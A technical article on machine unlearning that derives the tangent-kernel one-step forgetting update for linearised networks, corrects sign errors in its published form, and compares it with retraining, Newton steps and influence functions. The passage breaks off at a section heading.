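# Linearised networks and tangent-kernel approximations for machine unlearning: cost, accuracy and scale

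## What unlearning asks for and how a network is linearised

Machine unlearning is the task of turning a trained model into the model that training would have produced without some of the examples. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, 2026), and most early work on it responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to be forgotten, which someone may invoke after a company has already trained a model on their data. Copyright disputes and mislabelled examples raise the same technical problem.

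The training data splits into a forget set, which holds the examples to be removed, and a retain set, which holds all the others. Running the original training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone gives the retrained model, which unlearning tries to match without a second training run. Training is partly random, since the starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so retraining can produce many different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning as producing the same probability distribution over models as retraining does, and approximate unlearning as coming within a chosen tolerance of it. A common definition of the tolerance comes from differential privacy, a formal standard for limiting what a result reveals about any one person. For every set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model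 in the set may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. When ε = δ = 0, the two distributions are identical.

A model retrained without a particular photograph of a cat can often still classify it correctly, because the retain set contains many other cats. Unlearning therefore has to remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on that photograph. Triantafillou and colleagues would rather call this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the erasure of a whole concept or behaviour, while Yoon and colleagues would keep "unlearning" for this problem and rename the others. Under either name, the methods that linearise a network aim to match the retrained model.

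### The price of retraining and the measures of success

Retraining gives the right answer by definition, but removing ten photographs takes about as much computation as the original training run, and the next request takes as much again. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), who study deletion from databases of linked facts in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, call retraining at every request impractical. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) adds hardware cost and privacy restrictions to the obstacles, and Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) point out in *Forgetting Outside the Box* that the retain data may no longer be available. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports the runtime of the unlearning method divided by the runtime of retraining. Grading an unlearning method properly still requires a retrained model for comparison,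 which favours experiments at sizes where retraining is feasible.

Four measures recur, and for each of them the score to aim at is the retrained model's:

- Accuracy on the forget set. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) asks for a substantial reduction here, which makes sense when the forget set is an entire class that the retrained model has never seen. For a random handful of examples it is the wrong rule, since the retrained model may get most of them right.
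- Accuracy on the retain set and on a test set, meaning examples that no model trained on. A drop below the retrained model's level means that the method has damaged knowledge it should have left alone.
- Membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto train a small classifier to separate retain examples from test examples by how undecided the network's predictions are, then run it on the forget set. Too many hits mean incomplete forgetting. Too few are also a bad sign, because unusual outputs on exactly the deleted examples give them away.
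- Relearn time, the number of epochs (passes through the training data) that an unlearned model needs to fit the forget set again. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-NTK*, count epochs until the training loss on the forget set falls below 0.05 and give up after 100.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show why unlearning should be judged by more than one measure. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on 500 images per class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then used several methods to make it forget one class. The crudest method maximised the loss on the forget set. It reached zero accuracy on the forgotten class, as the retrained model did, but its accuracy on the retained classes was 14%, against 85% for the retrained model. It also needed 77 epochs to relearn the class, while the retrained model needed about 5. Another baseline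 gave the forgotten images random labels. It matched the retrained model on forget accuracy and nearly matched it on relearn time (4 epochs), but its accuracy on the retained classes was only 67%.

Relearn time needs particular care. It could not separate the methods on the largest vision transformer that Li and colleagues tried, because none of them, nor the retrained model, got the loss below 0.05 within 100 epochs. In the knowledge graphs that Fazel and colleagues study, facts predict one another, so even a model retrained without a fact partly recovers it when training continues. They therefore give the retrained model the same further training and count only how much more the unlearned model recovers.

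### The linearised network

Computing the retrained model directly is impractical for an ordinary network. Each training step depends on the weights produced by the earlier ones, so removing one example changes every later step. Linearisation avoids this problem by replacing the network with an approximation that is linear in the weights.

Let w be the list of the network's p weights, and let f(x; w) be its c outputs for an input x, one output per class. The linearised network is

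f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + J(x)(w − w₀).

Here w₀ is a fixed set of starting weights, usually those of a pre-trained network, and f(x; w₀) is that network's output before further training. The difference w − w₀ is how far each weight has moved. J(x) is the Jacobian, a table with c rows and p columns. Its entry in row k and column j is the derivative of output k with respect to weight j at w₀, which measures how fast that output changes as that weight changes. The predicted change in output k is the sum of each weight's movement multiplied by its entry in row k. With a single weight, the approximation is the tangent line to a curve.

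A toy network with one weight illustrates the approximation. Let f(x; w) = sin(wx) and w₀ = 1. The linearised version is sin(x) + x·cos(x)·(w − 1). For the input x = 1, moving the weight to 1.1 gives a true output of 0.891 and a close linearised output of 0.896. Moving it to 2 gives a true output of 0.909 and a linearised output of 1.382, which is too inaccurate to be useful. The difference between the two outputs is the linearisation error, and in this example it grows quickly as the weight moves away from w₀.

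"Linear" here means linear in the weights. The same formula is a straight line as a function of w, but it still depends on x through a sine and a cosine, and a real network's J(x) likewise depends on the input through all of the network's layers. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) train such models in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* and stress that they remain highly non-linear in the input. A linearised image classifier is therefore a far richer model than a linear regression on pixels, although fitting its weights is the same kind of problem.

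### The tangent kernel and the least-squares solution

Now stack the Jacobians of all n training examples on top of one another into a single matrix J, with one row per example and output. It has n·c rows and p columns. In the main experiments of *Forgetting Outside the Box*, with 500 images in five classes, that makes 2,500 rows, against millions of columns. The tangent kernel is

K = J Jᵀ,

a square table with one row and one column for each row of J. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and the abbreviation NTK comes from there. Each entry is the product of two rows of J, multiplied weight by weight and summed, and it works as a similarity score. If the entry for examples a and b is large, a small training step that corrects the output on b also shifts the output on a. If it is zero, training on b leaves the output on a alone.

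Suppose the developer trains the linearised network with squared error. Write Y for the stacked labels and f₀ for the stacked outputs at the starting weights, so that Y − f₀ is the gap that training has to close. A perfect fit requires J(w − w₀) = Y − f₀. When weights outnumber rows, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy this, and the question is which one gradient descent finds. The gradient of the squared error is always a weighted sum of the rows of J, so training that starts at w₀ can only move in those directions, and the total movement must have the form Jᵀa for some list of coefficients a. Substituting gives J Jᵀa = Y − f₀, hence a = K⁻¹(Y − f₀), and therefore

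w = w₀ + Jᵀ K⁻¹ (Y − f₀).

Among all the weight vectors that fit the data perfectly, this is the one closest to w₀. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the whole training path in closed form, and the expression above is where it ends after long training. (The appendix of *Forgetting Outside the Box* prints f₀ − Y in place of Y − f₀; only the sign used here fits the labels.)

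The closed form requires K to have an inverse, which it does only if no row of J is a linear combination of the others. This is impossible when J has more rows than there are weights, so the solution then uses the p-by-p matrix JᵀJ instead, which leads to a Newton step. Adding a penalty on the distance from w₀ also helps, because it replaces K with K + λI (where I is the identity matrix), which always has an inverse. The closed form also requires the squared error. Classifiers are normally trained with cross-entropy, a loss on predicted probabilities that has no closed-form solution, so the unlearning papers either treat the class labels as numerical targets or approximate the cross-entropy loss.

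Deletion is now a matter of bookkeeping. Removing an example removes its rows from J and its entries from Y − f₀, along with the matching rows and columns of K. Nothing else changes, because every surviving number comes from w₀ and from the retained examples. With a subscript r for the retain set and fᵣ for the starting outputs on it, the linearised network retrained without the forget set has weights

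w₀ + Jᵣᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ (Yᵣ − fᵣ).

Subtracting the solution on all the data from the solution on the retained data gives the weight change that turns the first model into the second. The next section derives this one-step update. The argument holds only if w₀ does not depend on the forget set. If the network was pre-trained on those examples, returning to w₀ does not remove their influence.

Two training examples, one retained and one deleted, show how the kernel affects unlearning in a network with one output. Suppose the pre-trained network's output is 1 below the label on both examples, each example has similarity 1 with itself, and the two have similarity s with each other. Training on both closes both gaps, while training on the retained example alone raises the output on the deleted one by s. If s = 0.9, the deleted example was nearly redundant, and the network still almost fits it after unlearning.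 If s = 0, the output on the deleted example returns to the pre-trained network's value.

### Two reasons to expect a network to stay near its linearisation

All of this is exact for the linearised network, but only as accurate for the real one as the linear approximation. That approximation becomes exact as the network's width goes to infinity. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a randomly initialised network grow infinitely wide, its tangent kernel converges to a fixed limit and stays constant throughout training. Lee and colleagues then proved, for squared error and a small enough learning rate, that the largest gap between the outputs of the network and its linearisation during training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is here the width. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many weights that their combined effect still changes the output as much as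 training requires.

The theorem covers random starting weights, a fixed data set and a width that goes to infinity. In experiments, Lee and colleagues saw the gap widen as the data set grew, although extra width could offset this. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) states that networks of practical width generally differ from the kernel's prediction. The theorem is therefore a reason to try linearisation, but it does not guarantee that linearisation will be accurate for any particular model.

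Unlearning research mostly relies on a separate assumption. Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained network, and Golatkar, Achille and Soatto assume that this leaves the weights close to their pre-trained values, so that a tangent taken there stays accurate without infinite width. To help keep the weights close, they use a form of weight decay that pulls them towards the pre-trained values during training, rather than towards zero as standard weight decay does.

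Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) object in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that several earlier analyses simply assumed that fine-tuned weights stay close to their starting values, when the distance can be substantial. They prove that a pull of strength λ towards the starting weights keeps this distance within a fixed limit proportional to 1/λ, whereas without the pull their upper limit grows in proportion to training time. Even with the pull, their limit on the linearisation error grows with training time, and too strong a pull can make the fine-tuned model worse at its task. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, connect the wide-network and fine-tuning arguments by extending the wide-network result to a simplified transformer that starts from pre-trained weights.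 This gives the fine-tuning assumption more theoretical support, but only for sufficiently wide networks. Whether the assumption holds for the networks people want to unlearn from has to be tested empirically, a question taken up later in comparing the one-step update with retraining.

### Approximating a network afterwards, or training a linearised one

Researchers have used the linearised network in two ways. One is to approximate an ordinary network after training, as *Forgetting Outside the Box* does. The developer fine-tunes the full non-linear network as usual and, when a deletion request arrives, computes the weight change that would be right for the linearised network and adds it to the real weights. The classifier is as good as ordinary training can make it, but any linearisation error makes the forgetting less accurate. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto add random noise to the weights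 partly to cover such errors.

The other way is to train a linearised network from the start and deploy it. In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, the model has core weights, which come from ordinary training on data that nobody will ask to delete, and user weights, which enter linearly and hold everything learned from the deletable data. Because the deployed model is linear in its user weights, the least-squares argument applies directly, provided the developer can solve the resulting equations accurately. Setting the user weights to zero removes all the user data at once. Linearisation error no longer affects the forgetting, but the linearised network may classify less accurately than the ordinary network it replaces. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) still uses this construction for its neural-network experiments.

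*Mixed-Privacy Forgetting* shares three of its five authors with *Forgetting Outside the Box* and explains why they switched methods. The earlier after-the-fact approximation lost accuracy on larger data sets, and the computation it required grew with the square of the number of samples.

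## The one-step forgetting update computed from the tangent kernel

A developer could obtain the one-step update by computing the two closed-form solutions above and subtracting. Golatkar and colleagues instead merge them into one formula. The merged formula shows which weight changes the update can make and what determines their size. Rederiving it also reveals two sign errors in the published version.

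### Subtracting one solution from the other

Order the training examples so that the retained ones come first. The Jacobian is then Jᵣ stacked on top of J_f, and the tangent kernel splits into blocks. Kᵣ holds the similarities among retained examples, K_f those among forgotten examples, and K_rf those between the two, with retained examples in its rows and forgotten ones in its columns. Write gᵣ and g_f for the retained and forgotten parts of the gap Y − f₀. Training on everything leads to the weights

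w_all = w₀ + Jᵣᵀaᵣ + J_fᵀa_f,

where the coefficients aᵣ and a_f solve

Kᵣ aᵣ + K_rf a_f = gᵣ,

K_rfᵀ aᵣ + K_f a_f = g_f.

The upper equation gives aᵣ = Kᵣ⁻¹(gᵣ − K_rf a_f). Substituting this into the lower one and collecting the terms in a_f gives

(K_f − K_rfᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ K_rf) a_f = g_f − K_rfᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ gᵣ.

Let M be the inverse of the matrix on the left and V the vector on the right, so that a_f = M V. (This elimination is block inversion in a compact form. The appendix of *Forgetting Outside the Box* does the same job by writing out all four blocks of K⁻¹.) Putting both sets of coefficients back into the weights gives

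w_all = w₀ + Jᵣᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ gᵣ + (J_fᵀ − Jᵣᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ K_rf) M V.

The first two terms on the right are exactly the weights of the linearised network retrained on the retain set. Since K_rf = Jᵣ J_fᵀ, the bracket equals P J_fᵀ with P = I − Jᵣᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ Jᵣ. The one-step update is therefore

w_retrained − w_all = −P J_fᵀ M V.

The product K_rfᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ gᵣ is the amount by which training on the retain set alone would change the outputs on the forgotten examples. V is therefore the label minus the retrained linearised network's prediction, which is the error that network would make on the forgotten examples. If training on the retain set alone is enough to predict a forgotten photograph's label exactly, V is zero and the weights do not change.

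P is a projection that removes from a direction in weight space any part that is a linear combination of the retained rows. Multiplying out gives Jᵣ P = 0, so a step of this form cannot change the linearised outputs on any retained example. Many directions usually remain available for the update. For example, 475 retained images in five classes rule out at most 2,375 directions out of millions.

M sets the step inside that space so that it corrects the forgotten outputs by the right amount. Its inverse is J_f P J_fᵀ, the forget set's tangent kernel after the projection has removed everything shared with the retain set. Multiplying the update by J_f shows that the forgotten outputs change by −M⁻¹ M V = −V, so they move from the labels, which the network fitted, to the retrained network's predictions.

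M also causes some problems in practice. Suppose a retained and a forgotten photograph each have similarity 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other, but their labels disagree, so that the gap is 1 on the retained one and −1 on the forgotten one. Then V is −1.99 and M is about 50, and the step is about 14 times as long as the entire movement needed to fit the retained photograph alone. Mislabelled near-duplicates are obvious candidates for deletion, but the tangent approximation is least reliable over steps that long. Li and colleagues mention concerns about the method's numerical instability, which can arise in at least this way.

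### A deletion worked by hand

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, and starts at weights (0, 0), where it outputs 0 on every example. The retained example has Jacobian row (1, 0) and target 1. The example to forget has Jacobian row (1, 1) and target 3.

Training on both examples solves w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 3, which gives the weights (1, 2). Training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0). The second weight stays at 0 because the retained row has a zero in its second entry, so gradient descent never changes that weight. The correct shift is (1, 0) − (1, 2) = (0, −2).

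The formula should reproduce this. Here Kᵣ = 1, K_rf = 1 and K_f = 2. P removes the first coordinate and keeps the second, so P J_fᵀ = (0, 1), and M = 1/(2 − 1) = 1. The retrained model would output 1 on the forgotten example, whose label is 3, so V = 3 − 1 = 2. The update is −(0, 1) × 1 × 2 = (0, −2), as required. The output on the forgotten example falls from 3 to 1, and the output on the retained example stays at 1.

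### The formula as printed

*Forgetting Outside the Box* states the shift in its proposition as +P J_fᵀ M V, with V = g_f + K_rfᵀ Kᵣ⁻¹ gᵣ. This differs from the result derived here in two ways: the overall sign is reversed, and the retain term inside V has a plus where the algebra gives a minus. In the two-weight example, the printed version gives V = 4 and a shift of (0, 4). This moves the weights to (1, 6) and raises the output on the example the model is supposed to forget from 3 to 7.

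The appendix shows where both errors come in. Its derivation starts from the reversed gap f₀ − Y mentioned earlier, and the overall sign stays flipped from there to the end. The next-to-last line still subtracts the retain term inside V, as it should. The last line turns the retain gap around without changing the sign in front of it, and so ends up adding the two terms. (The appendix also defines the retain kernel as JᵣᵀJᵣ, which should be JᵣJᵣᵀ.)

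Two later papers, one by Li and colleagues and the other *The Unseen Threat* by Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), repeat the plus signs and also print V with K_f⁻¹ where Kᵣ⁻¹ belongs. The papers share two authors, so the formula in the later one probably came from the earlier one. This version can't be right because the matrix dimensions don't match. With 25 forgotten and 475 retained images in five classes, K_rfᵀ has 125 rows and 2,375 columns. It can multiply the inverse of Kᵣ, which has 2,375 rows, but not the inverse of K_f, which has 125. In the two-weight example, each set contains only one example, so the dimensions do match and the formula returns a wrong number.

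| Version | V | Shift | Output on the forgotten example (3 before the update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived above | 2 | (0, −2) | 1, as after retraining |
| Next-to-last line of the 2020 appendix | 2 | (0, 2) | 5 |
| Proposition as printed in 2020 | 4 | (0, 4) | 7 |
| With K_f⁻¹ in V, as in the later papers | 3.5 | (0, 3.5) | 6.5 |

All four versions contain P, so they all leave the retained output at exactly 1. Someone who coded the wrong formula would not detect the error by checking accuracy on the retain set.

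The errors are most likely confined to the write-up, since the experiments ran on code that need not contain the paper's misprints. Golatkar released that code on GitHub as *SelectiveForgetting*, with the main part in the notebook Forgetting.ipynb, and Hsu and colleagues followed that implementation for their own tests. The published results also fit a correctly signed step much better than a reversed one. Golatkar and colleagues measured how far the outputs on the forget set were from those of a retrained network, at points along the line from the original weights to the updated ones. The distance shrank along the way and was smallest at the end of the step, whereas a shift with the wrong sign should have increased it. Anyone reimplementing the method can avoid the issue by computing the two endpoints separately and subtracting, and can use the two-weight example as a test.

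### Why a Newton step is not enough

The same three researchers had already tried a different calculation. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, treat the loss as a quadratic function of the weights and training as a smooth slide down its gradient. Under those assumptions they can rewind training on all the data to the shared starting weights and replay it on the retain set. Once training has converged, the rewinding and replaying collapse into a single Newton step,

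w − H⁻¹ ∇Lᵣ(w),

where Lᵣ is the loss on the retain set, ∇Lᵣ its gradient and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Certified removal, a method that Guo and colleagues designed for linear models, takes the same step. Hsu and colleagues, who include it among their baselines, apply it only to the final layer of a network and leave the layers below untouched.

For a linearised network with squared error, H is JᵣᵀJᵣ, which has no inverse when weights outnumber retained rows, as they usually do in deep networks. In the two-weight example it is

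JᵣᵀJᵣ = [1 0; 0 0],

and the zero in the corner means that the retain loss does not depend on the second weight at all.

Using a generalised inverse does not fix the method. The trained model at (1, 2) already fits the retained example perfectly, so the gradient of the retain loss is zero there, and so is the Newton step, whichever inverse is used. The weights stay at (1, 2) and nothing is forgotten. The retain loss is equally low at (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 50). Retraining on the retained example alone reaches (1, 0) because it starts at (0, 0) and the example does not change the second weight. The retain loss does not depend on this starting point, but the kernel solution does, because it is the perfect fit closest to w₀.

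The Newton step and the kernel formula agree on the linearised network once training includes weight decay towards w₀. Suppose the loss in the example gains a penalty of half the squared distance from w₀ (λ = 1), and the squared error is also halved. Training on both examples now gives (1, 1), and training on the retained one alone gives (0.5, 0). The penalised retain loss has an invertible Hessian, and its gradient at (1, 1) is no longer zero because the penalty acts on both weights. The Newton step is (−0.5, −1), which is correct, and the kernel formula gives the same shift when λ is added to the diagonals of Kᵣ and K_f. The reason to prefer the kernel is then its size. The Hessian has one row per weight, so it is millions by millions for an ordinary image classifier, while the retain kernel in the 2020 experiments is 2,375 by 2,375.

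Fisher forgetting, the practical method from the 2019 paper, avoids inverting the full Hessian by using the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in the weights, and it coincides with the Hessian for the linearised network with squared error. The version used as a baseline in 2020 adds random noise to the trained weights without computing a shift. The inverse of the Fisher matrix sets the amount of noise in each direction, so weights with little effect on the retained predictions receive the most. If training without the forget set would have produced weights far from the trained ones, the noise has to be large enough to cover the whole distance, whereas the one-step update moves the weights most of the way before any noise is added.

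### Corrections for a real network

Unlike the model in the derivation, a real classifier is not linear in its weights, uses a cross-entropy loss, and is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes discrete steps on small batches. Golatkar and colleagues make five adjustments to account for these differences.

**Noise.** The noise that they add after the shift is Gaussian and shaped by the inverse Fisher matrix, which they compute on the retain set at the shifted weights. The earlier paper shows how much the shift saves. Suppose the same noise, with covariance Σ, goes onto the shifted weights and onto the weights of the retrained model, and let Δw be the distance left between the two. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the information about the forget set which anyone could extract from the weights is then at most

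½ Δwᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δw,

averaged over the random seeds of training. The bound depends on the square of the distance. A shift that removes nine tenths of the distance lowers it a hundredfold for the same noise, or reaches the same bound with a tenth of the noise. Evaluating the bound takes a retrained model for comparison, so it is a tool for research and not something to run at every deletion request.

The 2020 paper adds a second bound, on the information available to an attacker who can only query the model and see its outputs. This bound replaces Δw with the difference between the two networks' outputs on the queried images. Large networks have many directions in weight space that barely affect the outputs, so two models can have very different weights but similar outputs. In the experiments, the bound for a single query was orders of magnitude lower than the bound for the weights at the same test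 accuracy. Images from the forget set revealed more information than retained or test images did, and the analysis allows for purpose-built queries that would reveal even more. In every case, adding more noise reduced the remaining information but raised the test error.

**Weight decay towards the starting weights** helps keep the tangent accurate and also replaces K with K + λI throughout the formula. P is then no longer an exact projection, and retained outputs can move a little. This is correct, because retraining with a penalty would move them too. In the λ = 1 example, the retained output falls from 1 to 0.5. The penalty also reduces the large steps caused by near-duplicates. With λ = 0.1, the strength used in the paper, the step for the two photographs with conflicting labels shrinks from about 14 units to about 1.5.

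**An identity matrix in place of the loss curvature.** To handle cross-entropy, Golatkar and colleagues approximate the gradient of the loss as a linear function of the outputs. In principle, this puts the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs in front of the kernel, but they found that using the identity matrix instead worked better. They suggest that the true curvature is misleading when the network is very confident. For a two-class prediction of probability q, the curvature is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so confident examples contribute almost nothing to the calculation. The identity matrix weights every example equally, as in ordinary least squares.

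The Jacobian at the trained weights gave a better direction than the Jacobian at the pre-trained weights. The two would be identical if the network were linear, so the difference is a sign that the network had left the strictly linear regime.

V measures the gap between the network's outputs and its targets at w₀, before training. If an implementation takes the outputs as well as the Jacobian from the trained weights, V is zero for any network that fits its numerical targets exactly, and the formula returns no update. This happens in the two-weight model at (1, 2). Within the linear approximation, the solution is to estimate the output at w₀ as f(x; w_all) + J(x)(w₀ − w_all) and use that to compute V. Hsu and colleagues print V with the trained network's outputs. A classifier trained with cross-entropy does not fit its labels exactly, so V would not be zero there, but it would no longer be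 the quantity in the derivation.

**The trapezium rescaling.** The linearised calculation found roughly the right direction but usually undershot, because SGD travelled further than the linearised network did. Golatkar and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the learning rate of continuous gradient descent and that of SGD in discrete steps. Their remedy is geometric. They know three points: the two linearised endpoints, with and without the forget set, and the real trained weights. They treat these as three corners of an isosceles trapezium and take the fourth corner as their estimate of the real retrained weights. The real step then runs parallel to the linearised one, and its length is

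linearised step + 2 sin α × (distance from the linearised endpoint to the real trained weights),

where α is the angle by which the two slanted sides lean outwards. If the linearised step has length 1, the slanted side has length 2 and sin α is 0.25, the real step has length 2. For a truly linear network the slanted sides shrink to nothing and the correction disappears.

The tangent kernel gives the direction of the update, but the length depends on assuming that the real endpoints form a trapezium with the linearised ones. That assumption is plausible but unproven, so the update is less of a pure calculation than the derivation suggests. The paper reports that using the identity matrix and linearising at the trained weights were both observed to help, but it gives no numbers, so how much each contributes to the final result is unclear.

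### The experiment with 500 images

Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on small versions of CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a collection of faces drawn from the larger VGG-Faces set. For each data set, they used 500 training images, 100 from each of the first five classes, and another 500 images for testing. The forget set was 25 random training images from one class, or 5% of the training data. These were only a quarter of their class, so the retrained network should still recognise many of them.

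The experiments used two convolutional networks, All-CNN and ResNet-18, pre-trained on related data sets with other classes (CIFAR-100 and Lacuna-100), and fine-tuned all the weights until the training error reached zero. Several choices kept the fine-tuning close to the linear approximation. The weight decay was 0.1, 200 times its pre-training value. The running averages in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, were frozen to simplify the training dynamics. A developer who wants to use the update in this form therefore has to prepare for it before training the original model, although the model remains an ordinary non-linear network.

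The comparison covered the original model, Fisher noise, further fine-tuning on the retain set, and full retraining without the 25 images. Each experiment ran three times. The paper plots the results against a band showing the range of the retrained models, and a good method's results should fall within that band.

- The one-step update landed in the band on forget, retain and test error, and its relearn time was closer to retraining than that of the other methods. (Relearn time here is the first epoch at which the loss on the forget set falls below a threshold set by the original model's loss on it.)
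- Fisher noise could reach the same level of forgetting only with a high error on the retain and test sets. The original and the retrained weights were far apart, and noise strong enough to hide that distance also wiped out knowledge of the retained images.
- Fine-tuning on the retain set did poorly on every measure. A network that already fits the retained images has almost no gradient left to follow, which is the Newton step's problem again in a different form.
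- In the membership-inference test the updated network was about as hard to attack as a retrained one. The attack still recognised the forgotten images after fine-tuning. After Fisher noise it flagged too few of them.

Along the path of the update, the predictions on the forget set also approached those of the retrained network, while the predictions on the retain set, which were already close, hardly changed. P guarantees this stability on the retain set only for the linearised network without weight decay, so seeing it in a real network is some evidence for the approximation. In further plots, the training paths with and without the 25 images stayed close together, and the loss surface around the pre-trained weights looked smooth and almost convex. In the appendix, the pattern was the same for both networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection.

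This is good evidence that the kernel gives a useful direction for networks fine-tuned on a few hundred images, but weaker evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere. With three runs and 25 deleted images, the forget-set measures have wide margins of error, and a single image accounts for four percentage points. Of the two competing methods, one came from the same researchers and the other, fine-tuning, is about the weakest baseline available. The small scale also reflects a limit of the method, which Golatkar and colleagues concede is "not yet scalable to production level".

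## How closely the one-step update matches retraining

The one-step update is exact for a linearised network trained to convergence on squared error. A real classifier differs from this ideal in four ways. First, its outputs are not linear in the weights, so the linear formula diverges from them. Second, its tangent kernel changes during training because it is built from derivatives that depend on the weights. Third, training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Fourth, stochastic training can produce a different model on each run, so even a perfect method could only produce one of the possible retrained models.

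### Splitting the error into parts

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured several such errors separately for the influence function, a close relative of the one-step update. An influence function estimates how the trained weights would differ if one example were missing from the training data. It is a Newton step from the trained weights, with a small multiple of the identity (the damping term) added to the matrix of second derivatives to make it invertible. Bae and colleagues went from real retraining to this estimate in five stages and recorded how much the network's outputs changed at each stage.

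- The warm-start gap arises because retraining begins at the original starting weights, while an influence function begins at the trained ones. When many weight vectors fit the data, the two starts lead to different solutions.
- The proximity gap comes from the damping term, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights. Real retraining has no such penalty.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early. Further training then improves the fit to all the other examples too, and an influence function leaves that improvement out.
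- Linearisation error comes from treating the response to the deletion as linear.
- Solver error comes from inverting the matrix only approximately.

They deleted 20 random examples from each data set, one at a time. The table gives the average change in the outputs on the training data for four of their models. The scales differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
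|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two small medical data sets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, pictures of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Influence functions match retraining badly, but mostly for reasons other than linearisation. For ResNet-20 on the digits, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of only 0.09 with the changes that retraining produced. The correlation was 0.81 with the changes produced by dropping the example while keeping the network's other predictions and its weights close to their current values.

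The one-step update computes both endpoints from w₀, so it avoids the warm-start gap as long as the network is linear. That gap makes up about a third or more of the total for each neural network in the table. The proximity gap also mostly disappears. The penalty λ in the kernel formula pulls the weights towards w₀, so the formula describes the real procedure if training used weight decay of the same strength towards the same point. A gap then opens only if a developer raises λ further to make the kernel easier to invert.

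Non-convergence does carry over, although in a different form. Bae and colleagues trained their retrained networks for half as long again as the originals, so part of their gap is the effect of extra training. In unlearning, the original and the retrained model would normally follow the same schedule. The remaining problem is that the formula subtracts one fully converged solution from another, when both real runs stopped earlier. The closed form that Lee and colleagues derived shows what early stopping does. After training for a time t at learning rate η, a direction in which the kernel has eigenvalue μ has closed only a fraction

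1 − e^(−ημt)

of its gap. When a direction with μ = 1 has closed 95% of its gap, one with μ = 0.01 has closed 3%. The plain inverse K⁻¹ treats both as finished, so the update can undo movement that training never made. Adding 1/(ηt) to the diagonal of the kernel is a cheap correction. Fazel and colleagues show that, for a small enough learning rate, this fits every direction to within a factor of two of what gradient descent does in the same time.

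The one-step update also has linearisation error, but the near-zero values in the table don't apply to it. Those values are for the small change in weights after deleting one example, with damping to limit that change. The one-step update uses a single Jacobian for the entire change from w₀ to the trained weights. It also has to delete groups, and when Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data from a network with two hidden layers, the linearisation error rose sharply. However, training with and without the forget set changes the weights in mostly the same way, so any error that affects both runs equally cancels in the subtraction.

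With a few thousand rows, the kernel can be inverted directly, so solver error matters little unless near-duplicate rows make the inversion unstable. The decomposition largely excludes variation from random seeds, because the retraining runs started from the same initial weights as the original run and used the same batch order for as long as that run lasted.

### Why more data worsens the match

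Fitting more examples takes the weights further from w₀. In the linearised network, the shortest movement that fits all the training data has squared length

gᵀ K⁻¹ g,

where g is the gap Y − f₀. Each new example adds a condition that the weights must satisfy, so this length can never shrink. In the two-weight example it is 1 for the retained example alone and √5 ≈ 2.24 for both. If n examples each have a gap of 1, similarity 1 with themselves and no similarity with one another, the distance is √n.

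The first term that linearisation ignores grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Ten times as many unrelated examples can therefore mean about ten times the error, if the outputs curve equally in all directions. Real images overlap, so the error should grow more slowly in practice. But with the same batch size and number of epochs, training on 5,000 images also takes ten times as many steps as training on 500, and the upper limit that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proved for the linearisation error grows with training time. This is a plausible reason why Golatkar and colleagues saw the update lose accuracy on larger data sets.

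Widening the network reduces the linearisation error, but slowly. Lee and colleagues proved an upper limit on this error that shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so halving the limit takes four times the width, or about sixteen times as many weights in fully connected hidden layers. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of digits for 131,072 steps, and found that the relative change in the kernel fell faster than this, nearly halving when the width doubled. Bae and colleagues also saw linearisation error fall as they widened a network from 16 to 8,192 units per layer. Both experiments used small sets of digits, and 128 images is too few to tell how much width a large data set would need.

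### How the kernel changes in an ordinary network

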